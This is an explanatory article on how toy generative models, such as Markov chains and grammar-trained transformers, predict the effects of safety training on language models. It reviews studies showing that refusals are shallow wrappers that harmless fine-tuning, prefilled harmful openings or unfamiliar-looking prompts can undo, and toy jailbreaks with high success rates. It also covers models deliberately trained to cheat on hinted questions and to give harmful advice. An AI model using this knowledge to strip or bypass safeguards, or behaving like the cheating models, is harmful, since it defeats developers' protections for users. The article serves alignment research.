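# When Toy Generative Models Predict the Effects of Safety Training on Large Language Models

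## What is a toy generative model, and what would it mean for one to predict safety training?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program uses these probabilities to pick the next token and add it to the text. Nearly all such networks are transformers, which can use all the earlier tokens in their input to make each prediction. The largest have more than a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can fully explain what they compute.

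Like a large language model, a toy generative model produces sequences of symbols, but it is simple enough that a researcher knows its data source or its workings completely. It may be a table of probabilities, a handful of grammar rules, or a transformer of a few million parameters trained only on strings from a fully known source. Researchers use toy models to study what training does to a model. Some then draw conclusions about safety training, the later training meant to make a commercial model refuse harmful requests or drop unwanted behaviour. How far to trust such a conclusion depends on exactly what it claims, and stating that precisely requires some vocabulary.

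### From pretraining to safety training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network predicts each next token in a very large body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The resulting base model continues text fluently but follows instructions badly. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with a similar request about gravity.

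Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples. The first stage after pretraining is usually instruction tuning, which fine-tunes the model on instructions paired with good responses. Instruction tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, and it costs a small fraction as much as pretraining.

The simplest form of safety training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals, in which developers pair harmful requests with safe answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. In one experiment that Jurafsky and Martin describe, adding just 500 safety examples to a large instruction-tuning dataset made a model substantially less harmful.

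Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, comparing both probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the model made before DPO began.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader is often a second network trained on people's comparisons of answers. In its GPT-5.5 system card (2026), OpenAI describes reinforcement learning as the source of its models' long chains of thought, the reasoning they write before they answer.

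Unlearning trains the model directly against harmful answers. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version that minimises the loss on the safe answer minus a multiple of the loss on the harmful one. Loss is high when the model gives an answer little probability, so subtracting the harmful answer's loss trains the model to make that answer less likely.

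Developers still follow this general order. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) describes pretraining and then post-training towards the values in a published constitution, and mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. But the stages are less distinct than they were. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists alignment improvements ranging from the make-up of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. A toy model that treats safety training as one small adjustment at the end omits some of these changes.

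### Chains and grammars

A Markov chain is a process in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. These probabilities form a table with one row for each current symbol, and each row sums to 1. Under mild conditions, the share of time the chain spends on each symbol approaches a fixed value that does not depend on the starting symbol. Together, these shares are the chain's stationary distribution.

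*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that a real language model is itself a Markov chain if the "current symbol" is the entire contents of the model's context window. For a tiny network with two tokens and a context of three, the table has 14 rows, and Zekri and colleagues could plot all of it. For GPT-3, they estimate that the table has about 10^9632 non-zero entries, compared with some 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text. The theorem does not justify replacing that table with a toy model's two-row table.

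Chains also cannot represent nesting. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) is a set of rewriting rules with probabilities that generates strings with nested, language-like structure. For example, a grammar might have three rules for the symbol S.

- S → if S then S (probability 0.2)
- S → it rains (0.5)
- S → we wait (0.3)

Start from S and rewrite until no S remains:

S ⇒ if S then S ⇒ if it rains then S ⇒ if it rains then we wait

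The probability of this derivation is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.03. The grammar pairs each "if" with a "then", however many words come between them. A Markov chain over single words cannot guarantee that, because the word it generates after "rains" depends only on "rains", not on whether an earlier "if" still needs a "then".

Jain and colleagues built their synthetic data on a grammar of this type, with abstract symbols in place of words. They added symbols for operations to perform on the text and labelled certain combinations of operation and text unsafe. A refusal in this data is a single "null" token.

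### Three different simplifications

The word "toy" covers at least three ways of making an experiment simpler, and a study can use any of them without the others.

Toy data is data generated by a rule the researcher wrote. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) trained models on arithmetic expressions modulo 23 and varied only the mix of easy and hard expressions, keeping the tokenizer, network and training procedure fixed. With natural text, researchers can measure when a model learns each token, but they would find it hard to change the underlying difficulty without changing anything else.

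A small network is not necessarily a toy generative model, since it may train on ordinary web pages. Developers rely on small networks to plan large training runs. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models that used a thousandth of the computing power.

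Researchers can also train a simple behaviour into a real pretrained language model. The toolkit in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) fine-tunes models of roughly 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters on a few dozen arithmetic facts. Some facts follow a rule that builds on the arithmetic the model already knows, and others follow a rule that ordinary arithmetic does not supply. In such an experiment, only the fine-tuning task is artificial. Strictly speaking, the result is not a toy generative model, because nobody fully understands its inner workings.

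### A chain with two states

The smallest toy model that can predict anything about safety training is a Markov chain with two states, safe text and unsafe text. At each step, it moves from safe to unsafe text with probability 0.10 and from unsafe to safe text with probability 0.50.

In the long run, the model must enter unsafe text as often as it leaves it. If p is the probability of entering unsafe text, q the probability of leaving it, and u the share of time spent in it, then (1 − u)p = uq, so u = p / (p + q). With the numbers above, u is 0.10 / 0.60, or one sixth.

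Now let "safety training" cut the probability of entry from 0.10 to 0.01 and do nothing else. The unsafe share falls to 0.01 / 0.51, about 2%. By the usual measure of average harmfulness this is a fine result. Yet text that is already unsafe stays unsafe at the next step half the time, exactly as before. Compare it with a rival form of training that makes entry rarer and exit much easier:

| Chain | Probability of entering unsafe text | Probability of leaving it | Share of time unsafe | Chance that unsafe text stays unsafe |
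|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.50 | 16.7% | 50% |
| After training that blocks entry | 0.01 | 0.50 | 2.0% | 50% |
| After training that works on entry and exit | 0.02 | 0.98 | 2.0% | 2% |

On average the two trained chains are equally safe. They differ by a factor of 25 once unsafe text has begun.

That difference can be tested on real models. A tester gives a model harmful requests before and after safety training and records how often it starts to comply. The tester then writes the opening words of a harmful answer into the model's reply and records how often the model continues it. If training mainly keeps the model from starting harmful answers, the first rate will drop sharply and the second will hardly change. If training also makes it easier for the model to stop partway through one, both rates will drop.

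The entry probability corresponds to the probability that a real model opens an answer with a refusal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) estimated this probability for five models using 22 hand-checked refusal phrases. It was between 0.52 and 0.92 at first, and between 0.03 and 0.07 after fine-tuning on harmful examples. That experiment removes safety training, whereas the chain adds it, and the rate of refusal openings gives no information about persistence. The relevant evidence for persistence is that real refusals depend heavily on the first words of an answer.

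*Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a more ambitious chain of this kind. In its smallest example, refusing text continues as refusal with probability 0.7, and regular text turns into refusal with probability 0.2. Each training step slightly raises the 0.7 and lowers the 0.3 probability of leaving refusal by the same amount, while the probabilities for regular text stay fixed. The paper's theorem shows that after enough steps, 65 in the example, the chain almost never leaves refusal.

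The result depends entirely on the update rule. With the example's numbers, the growing probability exceeds 1 at the sixth step, which is impossible, and Kao and colleagues rescale the table in their simulations to prevent this. They also explicitly assume that fine-tuning a language model is equivalent to updating such a table step by step. Their simulated four-state chain behaves as the theorem requires, which is a check on the algebra. Only experiments can show whether gradient descent on a real network changes probabilities in that pattern.

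### Stating the claim exactly

König and colleagues offer a notation that makes the gap between toy and target explicit. Write ψ for the training recipe, which is everything a developer controls about how a model comes to be: architecture, data, random seeds and the rest. Let a be an intervention and y an outcome. The treatment effect is then

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

For that recipe, this is the expected outcome with the intervention minus the expected outcome without it. The symbol ∅ means no intervention, and E is the average over many repeated runs.

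In the chain where training blocks entry, training lowers the unsafe share from 16.7% to 2.0%, an effect of −14.7 percentage points, but has no effect on persistence. Even in a model with four numbers, the effect of safety training depends on which outcome is measured, so any claim about that effect has to specify the outcome.

At full scale, the formula requires an average over many copies of a frontier model with and without the intervention, which nobody can afford. Anthropic's helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 comes close to a control without the intervention, but it is only one model.

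An effect found in one setting has external validity if it also holds in the setting of interest. This requires τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′), where ψ′ is the recipe studied. The equality can fail even between two chains. If the chain's probability of leaving unsafe text is 0.02 instead of 0.50, the same training, which cuts the probability of entering unsafe text from 0.10 to 0.01, lowers the unsafe share from 83% to 33%. That is a drop of 50 points, compared with less than 15 in the original chain.

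A study has construct validity if what it manipulates and measures is what its question is about. If researchers want to know what pretraining on private data does, but fine-tune a finished model on such data because that is cheaper, they have changed the treatment. If they want to know whether a user can push a model into harmful text, but measure the long-run unsafe share, they have picked the wrong outcome. A deeper doubt about the two-state chain is whether editing one row of a table resembles safety training at all.

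The simplifications carry different risks. A small network trained with the original recipe mainly puts external validity in doubt, and König and colleagues argue that experiments on small models alone cannot remove that doubt. Planting a behaviour in a model of the right size mainly raises questions about construct validity. A small transformer trained on strings from a grammar has both problems, because its recipe, treatment and outcome all differ from the real ones.

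Most toy studies don't claim exact equality of effects, so it makes sense to grade their predictions at three levels. Direction is whether harmful output goes up or down. Mechanism is the internal cause of the change, such as blocked entry or easier exit. Size is how large the change is. A prediction can be right at one level and wrong at another. In the table, the two trained chains reduce the unsafe share by the same amount but through completely different mechanisms.

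Almost any toy model of safety training will predict that harmful output falls, so getting the direction right is informative only where the opposite was a live possibility. Kao and colleagues' test on a real model gives their theory partial support. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, with refusals in different positions, and had another model score its answers to 330 harmful instructions. The mean safety score was 0.35 without the training, 0.42 with refusals at the start of the answer, 0.46 with refusals placed deeper, and 0.61 with a scheme of rotated phrases that they favour on theoretical grounds. This order is encouraging, but the test measured safety scores rather than transition probabilities, and a different mechanism could have produced the same order. They also list the small models and datasets as a limitation.

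### Why anyone uses toys

Toy models leave much room for error, but researchers use them in good part because they are cheaper to train. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that one training run of an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens cost about $100,000. At that price, Allen-Zhu tried two or three learning rates per model and did not repeat runs with new random seeds. His synthetic runs, which used models of up to 100 million parameters, were 100 to 1,000 times cheaper, so a researcher can repeat them until chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the results.

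Toy models also have known answers. The unsafe share of the two-state chain is exactly one sixth, so a method that estimates it at one tenth is wrong, and researchers can establish this without relying on annotators or benchmarks. Researchers also control the data fully, so they can change one property and attribute the result to it. Part 4.1 of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), gives this reason for preferring toy models to ordinary pretraining experiments at university scale, where noise can hide the differences under study.

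Allen-Zhu then checked the toy's predictions in 64 large runs on real text, with models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, and they largely held. The synthetic experiments had favoured Canon layers, small additions that pass information between neighbouring tokens. In all four settings he tried with standard transformers, the worst run with these layers had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best run without them. The toy had predicted the direction of this effect, but its practical size came from the large runs. At 8 billion parameters, models with the layers needed about 30% fewer training tokens to reach the same score on the MMLU knowledge test. These predictions were about architecture, and he tested only base models because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would have added noise to the comparison.

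## Does safety fine-tuning remove a capability or only hide it?

A model that refuses a harmful request after safety training may have lost the ability to answer it, or may still have the ability but no longer use it. The refusals look the same either way. The difference matters once a company publishes the model's weights or lets customers train it further, because a hidden ability can come back.

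Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied this question in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), using models simple enough to examine internally. (Jain and co-author Lubana later wrote *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning*, in 2024.) They considered whether fine-tuning deletes an unwanted capability, favours another capability over it, or leaves it in place and hides it with a small added change, which they called a wrapper. They concluded that fine-tuning usually produces a wrapper.

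### A model that counts letters

Jain and colleagues built their simplest model without pretraining. They wrote a short program that counts how often the letter a occurs in a string, and used a tool called Tracr to compile it into the weights of a transformer. They then fine-tuned the transformer to count b instead. The fine-tuning strings could contain a planted pattern in which the number of b's exceeded the number of a's by a fixed amount. If that amount is 1, a string with four a's has five b's. A model can then answer correctly by still counting a's and adding 1, and it will fail only on strings without the pattern.

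They also trained a small transformer from scratch on strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG). Two symbols at the front of each string specified a task, such as counting, and the letter to apply it to. In pretraining, the letter to count was a, b or c, and it was b in 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the counting examples, depending on the run. In fine-tuning, it was always b. The share of fine-tuning strings with the planted pattern, here exactly one more b than a, ranged from 0% to 100%.

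Jain and colleagues define a capability by the function f that it computes, which in this case is the number of a's. A model has the capability if a linear readout from some layer gives f(x) for every input x in a stated domain. Because this can be any layer, a model can have a capability that never reaches its output. Fine-tuning might add a step g, such as adding 1, that turns f(x) into g(f(x)). The capability is *strongly relevant* to the new task if g(f(x)) is correct on every input the task could present. If it is correct only on the fine-tuning examples, because of something like the planted pattern, the capability is *weakly relevant* and g is a wrapper. In the analogous case of safety training, f would produce the harmful answer and g would replace it with a refusal.

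### Three ways to look for a lost skill

When b had been rare in pretraining and the planted pattern was common in fine-tuning, the model soon began to miscount occurrences of a. Judging only by its answers, it seemed to have forgotten how to count them. Jain and colleagues examined the model's internals with several tools, because any single tool can give misleading results.

The researchers used pruning to find the neurons whose deletion most improved the model's counting of a's. When the model had been fine-tuned at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and reduced accuracy on the new task. They also probed the model by training a linear classifier on each layer's activations. The classifier could still recover the number of a's, and in most conditions its accuracy rose through the layers much as it had before fine-tuning.

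To test whether the skill survived, Jain and colleagues used reverse fine-tuning: they took models that had been fine-tuned for 10,000 iterations and trained them to count a again. The skill returned within 100 to 1,000 iterations if b had been common in pretraining, and in about 3,000 if b had been rare. A control model that had learned to count b in pretraining, and then had to learn to count a, needed 4,500 iterations and a higher learning rate. So in the rare-b condition, where pruning had revealed a wrapper, recovering the skill took only a third fewer iterations than in the control, which is a real saving but far from immediate recovery.

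They repeated the experiment on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. They trained models to write stories with requested features, fine-tuned them in three ways to leave out plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model that had seen no twists in pretraining. One of the fine-tuning methods cut twists to 12% of stories, the same rate at which the control started, so the two can be compared directly. After 30 iterations of retraining, the fine-tuned model wrote twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300, the rates were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 the control had caught up. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, so each is probably based on a small number of stories. Still, every fine-tuned model wrote twists more often than the control at both 30 and 300 iterations.

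Two predictions follow for real language models. Training that uses a hidden capability should revive it faster than a model without the capability could learn it, and training on an apparently unrelated task can accidentally remove a safety wrapper. Jain and colleagues tested revival, using data from the original task. They inferred the accidental removal, which is the more troubling prospect for developers.

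Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan reached a related view the same year in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. They trained small transformers on a mixture of regression tasks, where the model has to infer the kind of task from the examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on one kind shifted that inference, so the model treated other prompts as if they belonged to the fine-tuning task, and its skill at them seemed to disappear. When the researchers altered a prompt to look less like the fine-tuning data while still requiring the same skill, part of the skill returned. The same approach recovered abilities that instruction tuning or safety training had suppressed in real language models. On this account, an unfamiliar-looking prompt can bypass the wrapper without removing it.

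### What harmless training does to refusals

When the counting experiments appeared, there was already public evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally strip safety training, so the toy model offered an explanation for a known result rather than a prediction. A month earlier, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) had reported the effects of fine-tuning two safety-trained chat models for one pass over Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-4 graded the models' answers to 330 harmful instructions. The share given the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

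Companies rarely publish their safety training in full, so it is hard to know what training on the Alpaca dataset had undone. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by starting from the Llama-2-7B base model and doing the instruction tuning and safety training themselves. Their model gave harmful answers to 3.3% of test prompts before training on Alpaca and 32.3% after.

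Customers often train a model on one task after another. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained three chat models on code generation, German news summaries and science questions, in all six orders. By the end, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B complied with harmful requests more often than before in every order, while Gemma-2-9B showed a smaller increase.

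| Source | Model | Harmless training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Hsiung and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, new safety training | Alpaca | 3.3% | 32.3% |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Mistral-7B | Three tasks in turn | 52.1% | 68.7% |
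| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Llama-3-8B | Three tasks in turn | 5.8% | 33.5% |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Gemma-2-9B | Three tasks in turn | 2.1% | 8.5% |

The teams used different prompts and graders, so the rows can't be compared, but the result in each row goes in the direction the toy model predicted. A model is unlikely to learn to give harmful answers from code exercises or news summaries, so the ability must have been there already. This is evidence that safety fine-tuning hides the ability rather than removing it.

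Hsiung and colleagues also tested a version of their model without safety training. It gave harmful answers to 63.3% of prompts at first and 55.3% after training on Alpaca. Safety training therefore reduced the rate of harmful answers by 60 percentage points before Alpaca training and by 23 points after it. Because training on harmless data removed most of the safeguard but left more than a third of it, describing safety training as a wrapper that is either on or off is too crude.

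The type and timing of harmless training also matter. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's runs, science questions raised Llama-3-8B's harmful compliance to only 10.4% when they came first, but the average was 47.7% when they came last. Hsiung and colleagues found that safeguards tended to last better when the safety data was less similar to the later task data. With 5,000 safety examples chosen for their similarity to Alpaca, the harmful share after training on Alpaca was 44.7%, compared with 39.7% for 5,000 dissimilar ones. With 1,000 examples the pattern was less clear, and a random selection did worse than either the similar or the dissimilar one. The counting experiments don't predict the size of any of these effects.

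Mixing safety examples into the later training largely prevents the erosion. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 safety examples to the 5,000 examples for each task, and trained the model to reproduce the supplied safe answers and to keep its outputs close to the original model's. Mistral-7B then complied with 7.4% of harmful requests, far below its starting rate. But it also refused 61.5% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 13.0%.

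The TinyStories control lacked twists, but none of these experiments includes a model that lacks the harmful ability altogether. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which opens with Jain and colleagues' wrapper claim, supplied one. The team pretrained language models of 6.9 billion parameters, some on unfiltered data and others on data with most of the text on dual-use biology removed. Dual-use biology can serve both harmful and legitimate ends. They then applied circuit breaking to an unfiltered model, training it to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. At first, filtering and circuit breaking suppressed the biology knowledge about equally well.

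O'Brien and colleagues then trained both the circuit-broken and the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and those models showed knowledge of dual-use biology again. The filtered models' scores did not change. Since the Wikipedia text taught the filtered models no measurable dual-use biology, the circuit-broken models must have kept their knowledge all along. This is the best evidence that unrelated training can remove a wrapper, though circuit breaking is a different treatment from training a model to refuse.

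### How long suppression lasts

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested both predictions on a deliberately planted behaviour. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and the smaller Qwen3-4B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that points to a wrong answer. They measured how often a model that answered correctly without the hint switched to the hinted answer with it. For GPT-OSS-20B, this rate rose from 26.1% to 70.3% after training on 2,000 examples, most of which contained a hint.

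SFT on 1,000 honest answers lowered the cheating rate to 5.9%. After further training on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to hints, it rose to 11.1%. In Qwen3-4B, the same further training was followed by a rise from 3.9% to 4.5%, which is within the noise. Unrelated training thus undid a little of the suppression in the first model and practically none in Qwen3-4B, and both models still cheated less than they had before the behaviour was planted.

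Retraining on the cheating itself was more effective. With 2,000 examples, GPT-OSS-20B went from 5.9% to 35.5%, a gain of about 30 points. The same number of examples had originally added 44 points. The two training runs may differ in other respects, but the comparison shows no sign of the head start that the toy models had.

He and colleagues also studied a broader fault in GPT-OSS-20B, which gives harmful advice on all sorts of everyday questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. SFT on general safety data reduced the share of harmful answers from 29.5% to 3.8%. Further training on unrelated reasoning data barely changed that share, and even 18,000 more examples of insecure code raised it only to 14.8%.

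Durability also depends on how developers suppress a behaviour. A form of reinforcement learning devised by He and colleagues starts some of the model's practice answers partway through a bad one, so that the model learns to recover. In terms of the two-state chain, this training targets both entry into unsafe text and exit from it. Cheating in GPT-OSS-20B fell to 2.0%, then rose to 4.1% after the unrelated training. After 2,000 cheating examples it reached 21.8%, compared with 35.5% for plain SFT. In Qwen3-4B, however, plain SFT withstood the 2,000 examples better.

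Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory of why suppression gives way. They split the change in a model's safety during SFT into the pull of the new data and a "rebound" that depends on the model's own current outputs. In the simplest version, where raising one token's score leaves the scores of other tokens alone, the rebound at a given point in an answer is

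R = −s·c₊ + (1 − s)·c₋

Here s is the probability that the answer is safe, and a negative R pushes the model towards unsafe answers. The terms c₊ and c₋ are the sums of the squared next-token probabilities within safe and unsafe answers, which measure how narrow each group is. With s = 0.95 and c₋ = 0.1, R is −0.945 if every safe answer opens with the same token (c₊ = 1) and −0.09 if ten openings are equally likely (c₊ = 0.1). A model that always refuses in the same words should therefore lose its safety much faster than one that varies its refusals.

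Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B agreed with the theory. Huang and colleagues used four sets of safety data, ranging from one fixed refusal template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets started at the same level of safety but lost it faster during later training, even when that training used harmless Alpaca data. The researchers could not measure the terms of the equation in real models, so the results match the theory only in their order. The theory also assumes that interactions between training examples stay roughly stable during fine-tuning.

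Huang and colleagues also found that safety-trained models quickly returned to their starting point when trained on unsafe answers, however long the safety training had lasted. The same thing happened in reverse: models that had learned misaligned behaviour lost it after a few steps of training on good data. Shallow change therefore seems to be a property of fine-tuning in general. But among models that had returned to the same measured behaviour, those that had received more of the original training relearned what it had taught them faster, so a safeguard that later training appears to have removed may only be hidden.

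### Removing a capability for good

Filtering the pretraining data avoids the problem because the model never acquires the capability. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of deliberate retraining on the missing subject, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and did not visibly harm unrelated abilities. However, a filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt, and developers must decide before pretraining what to leave out.

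In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran an unusually clean test of whether training removes a capability that a model already has or only hides it. They pretrained a model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle on text in both languages until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its behaviour, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. A third network, with random starting weights, learned to imitate the oracle in the same way.

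All three models were then trained on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while the random-start student learned about as slowly as the oracle. The result was the same for arithmetic, with multiplication and division in place of Korean. Two models can therefore give the same outputs but differ greatly in what they can do after a little more training. Jain and colleagues' layer-based definition of a capability allows for this difference.

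The random-start student also points to a remedy. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model and then trained a fresh network on its outputs, a procedure known as distillation. The new network learned the wanted skills and mostly left the unwanted ones behind. Since starting over is expensive, they also tried damaging the old weights only partly before the distillation:

θ_new = (1 − α)·θ_old + α·β·N

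Here θ_old is the weights after unlearning, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old network to discard. Larger values of α made relearning slower, but the repair required more compute. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it took 60 to 80% as much compute to produce.

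The remedy is promising but unproven at the scale of Gemma-2-2B, a real pretrained model. Lee and colleagues used a mild α of 0.25 and no noise. Relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge slowed in every configuration they tried, but the score on the general knowledge test MMLU was 4.88% lower, and other methods had similar trade-offs. They suspect that they distilled on too little text, equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

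### Where the wrapper claim runs out

Jain and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning "rarely" alters capabilities, and their experiments include exceptions. The TinyStories control model learned to write twists from 3,000 iterations of fine-tuning alone. Some of the grammar models counted b poorly after pretraining and improved during fine-tuning. So fine-tuning can add a capability, with a suitable learning rate and suitable data.

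The claim also covers only learning rates well below those of pretraining, typically by a factor of 10 to 1,000. When fine-tuning used a tenth of the pretraining rate, the probe was worse at finding the count of a in models that had rarely been trained on b. In the compiled model, the higher rate changed which letters the network attended to, but only when the fine-tuning strings lacked the planted pattern. When the strings contained this shortcut, the model kept the old computation and built on it. However, Qi and colleagues found that during fine-tuning on harmless data, larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more, while additional passes over the data did not necessarily do so.

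In these experiments, longer training still hid capabilities rather than removing them, but all the training runs were short by commercial standards. Huang and colleagues restrict their theory to SFT on limited data and leave open whether it holds at industrial scale.

The toy's wrapper occupied a handful of neurons, but it is less clear where the change sits in a real model. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) studied Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B after fine-tuning on seven different tasks, which had often damaged other abilities such as mathematics. They took the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, split it into components by size, and discarded the small ones. For a square weight matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median component. Without retraining, this reversed about 81% of the damage on average and kept 97% of the performance on the new task.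 It also restored safety behaviour that harmless fine-tuning had eroded.

This evidence suggests that the few large components carry what the model learned, while much of the damage comes from changes spread across the remaining ones. That fits the idea that harmless training can disturb a safeguard by accident, but it fits less well with the idea that a compact wrapper makes other abilities seem to vanish. However, the repair starts from the original weights, so it cannot show that the fine-tuned weights still contained the lost abilities.

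## Did a grammar-trained transformer describe correctly how refusal works?

A safety wrapper has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and change only the answers to the harmful ones. To see how a network does this, Jain and colleagues trained a small transformer on strings from a grammar in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning*. They concluded that safety training makes a small change to the weights, which acts almost entirely on unsafe inputs and moves the network's internal processing of them in a new direction.

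Work on real chat models supports that outline. In many of them, researchers can switch refusal on or off by changing the model's internal activations along a single direction. But some of the toy model's most striking numbers follow almost automatically from how it represents a refusal. It also cannot show how far into an answer safety training reaches, which has turned out to be a weakness of real safeguards.

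### Operators, operands and a one-token refusal

Jain and colleagues treat a request as an operator applied to an operand. In "design a bicycle", the operator is "design" and the operand is "bicycle". In their toy setup, the operand is a string of 15 to 25 symbols generated by a probabilistic context-free grammar, and the operator is a rule for replacing each symbol. Every input has two operators, which the model must apply in turn. Suppose the first turns x into y, y into z and z into x, and the second swaps x and y. The string "x z" first becomes "y x" and then "x y".

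Whether a real request is harmful depends on the combination of what is asked and what it is about. Designing a bomb is harmful, but designing a bicycle or asking about the history of bombs is not. To reproduce this, the researchers divided the branches of the grammar into two groups and gave each group its own list of unsafe operators. Of the ten operators in the safety training data, two are always unsafe, two are always safe, and six are unsafe only with text from the second group. The model therefore has to use both the operator and the text.

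The correct output for an unsafe input is a null token, which stands for a refusal, repeated for the length of the answer. The researchers used a single token because real models refuse in a few similar phrases. Their network was a transformer with six blocks and about three million parameters. They trained it for 100,000 steps on the grammar and the operators, then for 10,000 steps with SFT, DPO or unlearning. Every version then gave null tokens on unsafe inputs with at least 99.6% accuracy and followed instructions on safe inputs with at least 98.6% accuracy.

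### What safety training changed inside the toy

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions. Jain and colleagues averaged the activations of safe inputs to get a point μ_S, and those of unsafe inputs to get μ_U. For any input with activations a, they then computed

τ = ‖a − μ_U‖ − ‖a − μ_S‖

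where ‖·‖ is ordinary distance. An input that lies 8 units from the unsafe average and 2 from the safe one has a τ of 6. After safety training, safe inputs had positive values and unsafe inputs had negative ones, most clearly in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning pushed the two groups further apart than SFT did.

The researchers also looked for the change in the weights that caused this separation. One layer in each block multiplies its input by a matrix W. They subtracted the matrix before safety training from the matrix after it and called the difference ΔW. Linear algebra can break any matrix into simple parts, so that for an input a

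ΔW·a = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

Each part responds to inputs that point along its v and adds output along its u, with a strength of σ.

The u directions lay mostly outside the range of outputs that the old matrix could produce. If θ is the angle between u and that range, sin θ is 0 for a direction the old matrix could fully produce and 1 for an entirely new one. The values of sin θ were high enough that the researchers called ΔW and the old weights nearly orthogonal.

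A high sine on its own is weaker evidence than it seems. The matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs fill at most a quarter of the available dimensions, and even a random direction would typically have a sine of 0.87 or more. The more relevant comparison is with a baseline model that received extra training on ordinary instructions without any refusals, and its values were clearly lower.

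The v directions show which inputs trigger the change. Unsafe inputs pointed along the strongest of them and safe inputs hardly did, so ΔW left the processing of safe inputs almost untouched. To test this reading, the researchers replaced W with W + αΔW and raised α from 0, the model before safety training, to 1.5, which goes beyond the change made by safety training. Activations for safe and unsafe inputs moved further apart as α grew, which supported the reading. For SFT, going beyond the trained change also made the model more resistant to adversarial inputs while barely reducing its performance on safe ones.

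Next, the researchers measured how the activations in each group spread around that group's average. After DPO, about 62% of the variation among unsafe inputs in the last block lay along a single direction. Among safe inputs, the top direction accounted for only 12%, and safety training had barely changed their spread.

The last measurement was sensitivity, the fastest rate at which a tiny change in an input x can alter f(x), the model's score for its most likely next token. It equals the length of the gradient, ‖∇f(x)‖. Safety training lowered sensitivity for unsafe inputs and raised it for safe ones. Lower sensitivity should make it harder to find a small change to an unsafe input that undoes the refusal.

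### Why adversarial inputs escape

An adversarial input, or jailbreak, is a request altered so that a safety-trained model complies with it. Jain and colleagues built toy versions that mixed safe and unsafe elements, used operators missing from the safety training data, or added material optimised against the model. The first two types had success rates from 31.5% to 97.2% against the DPO model with the higher learning rate.

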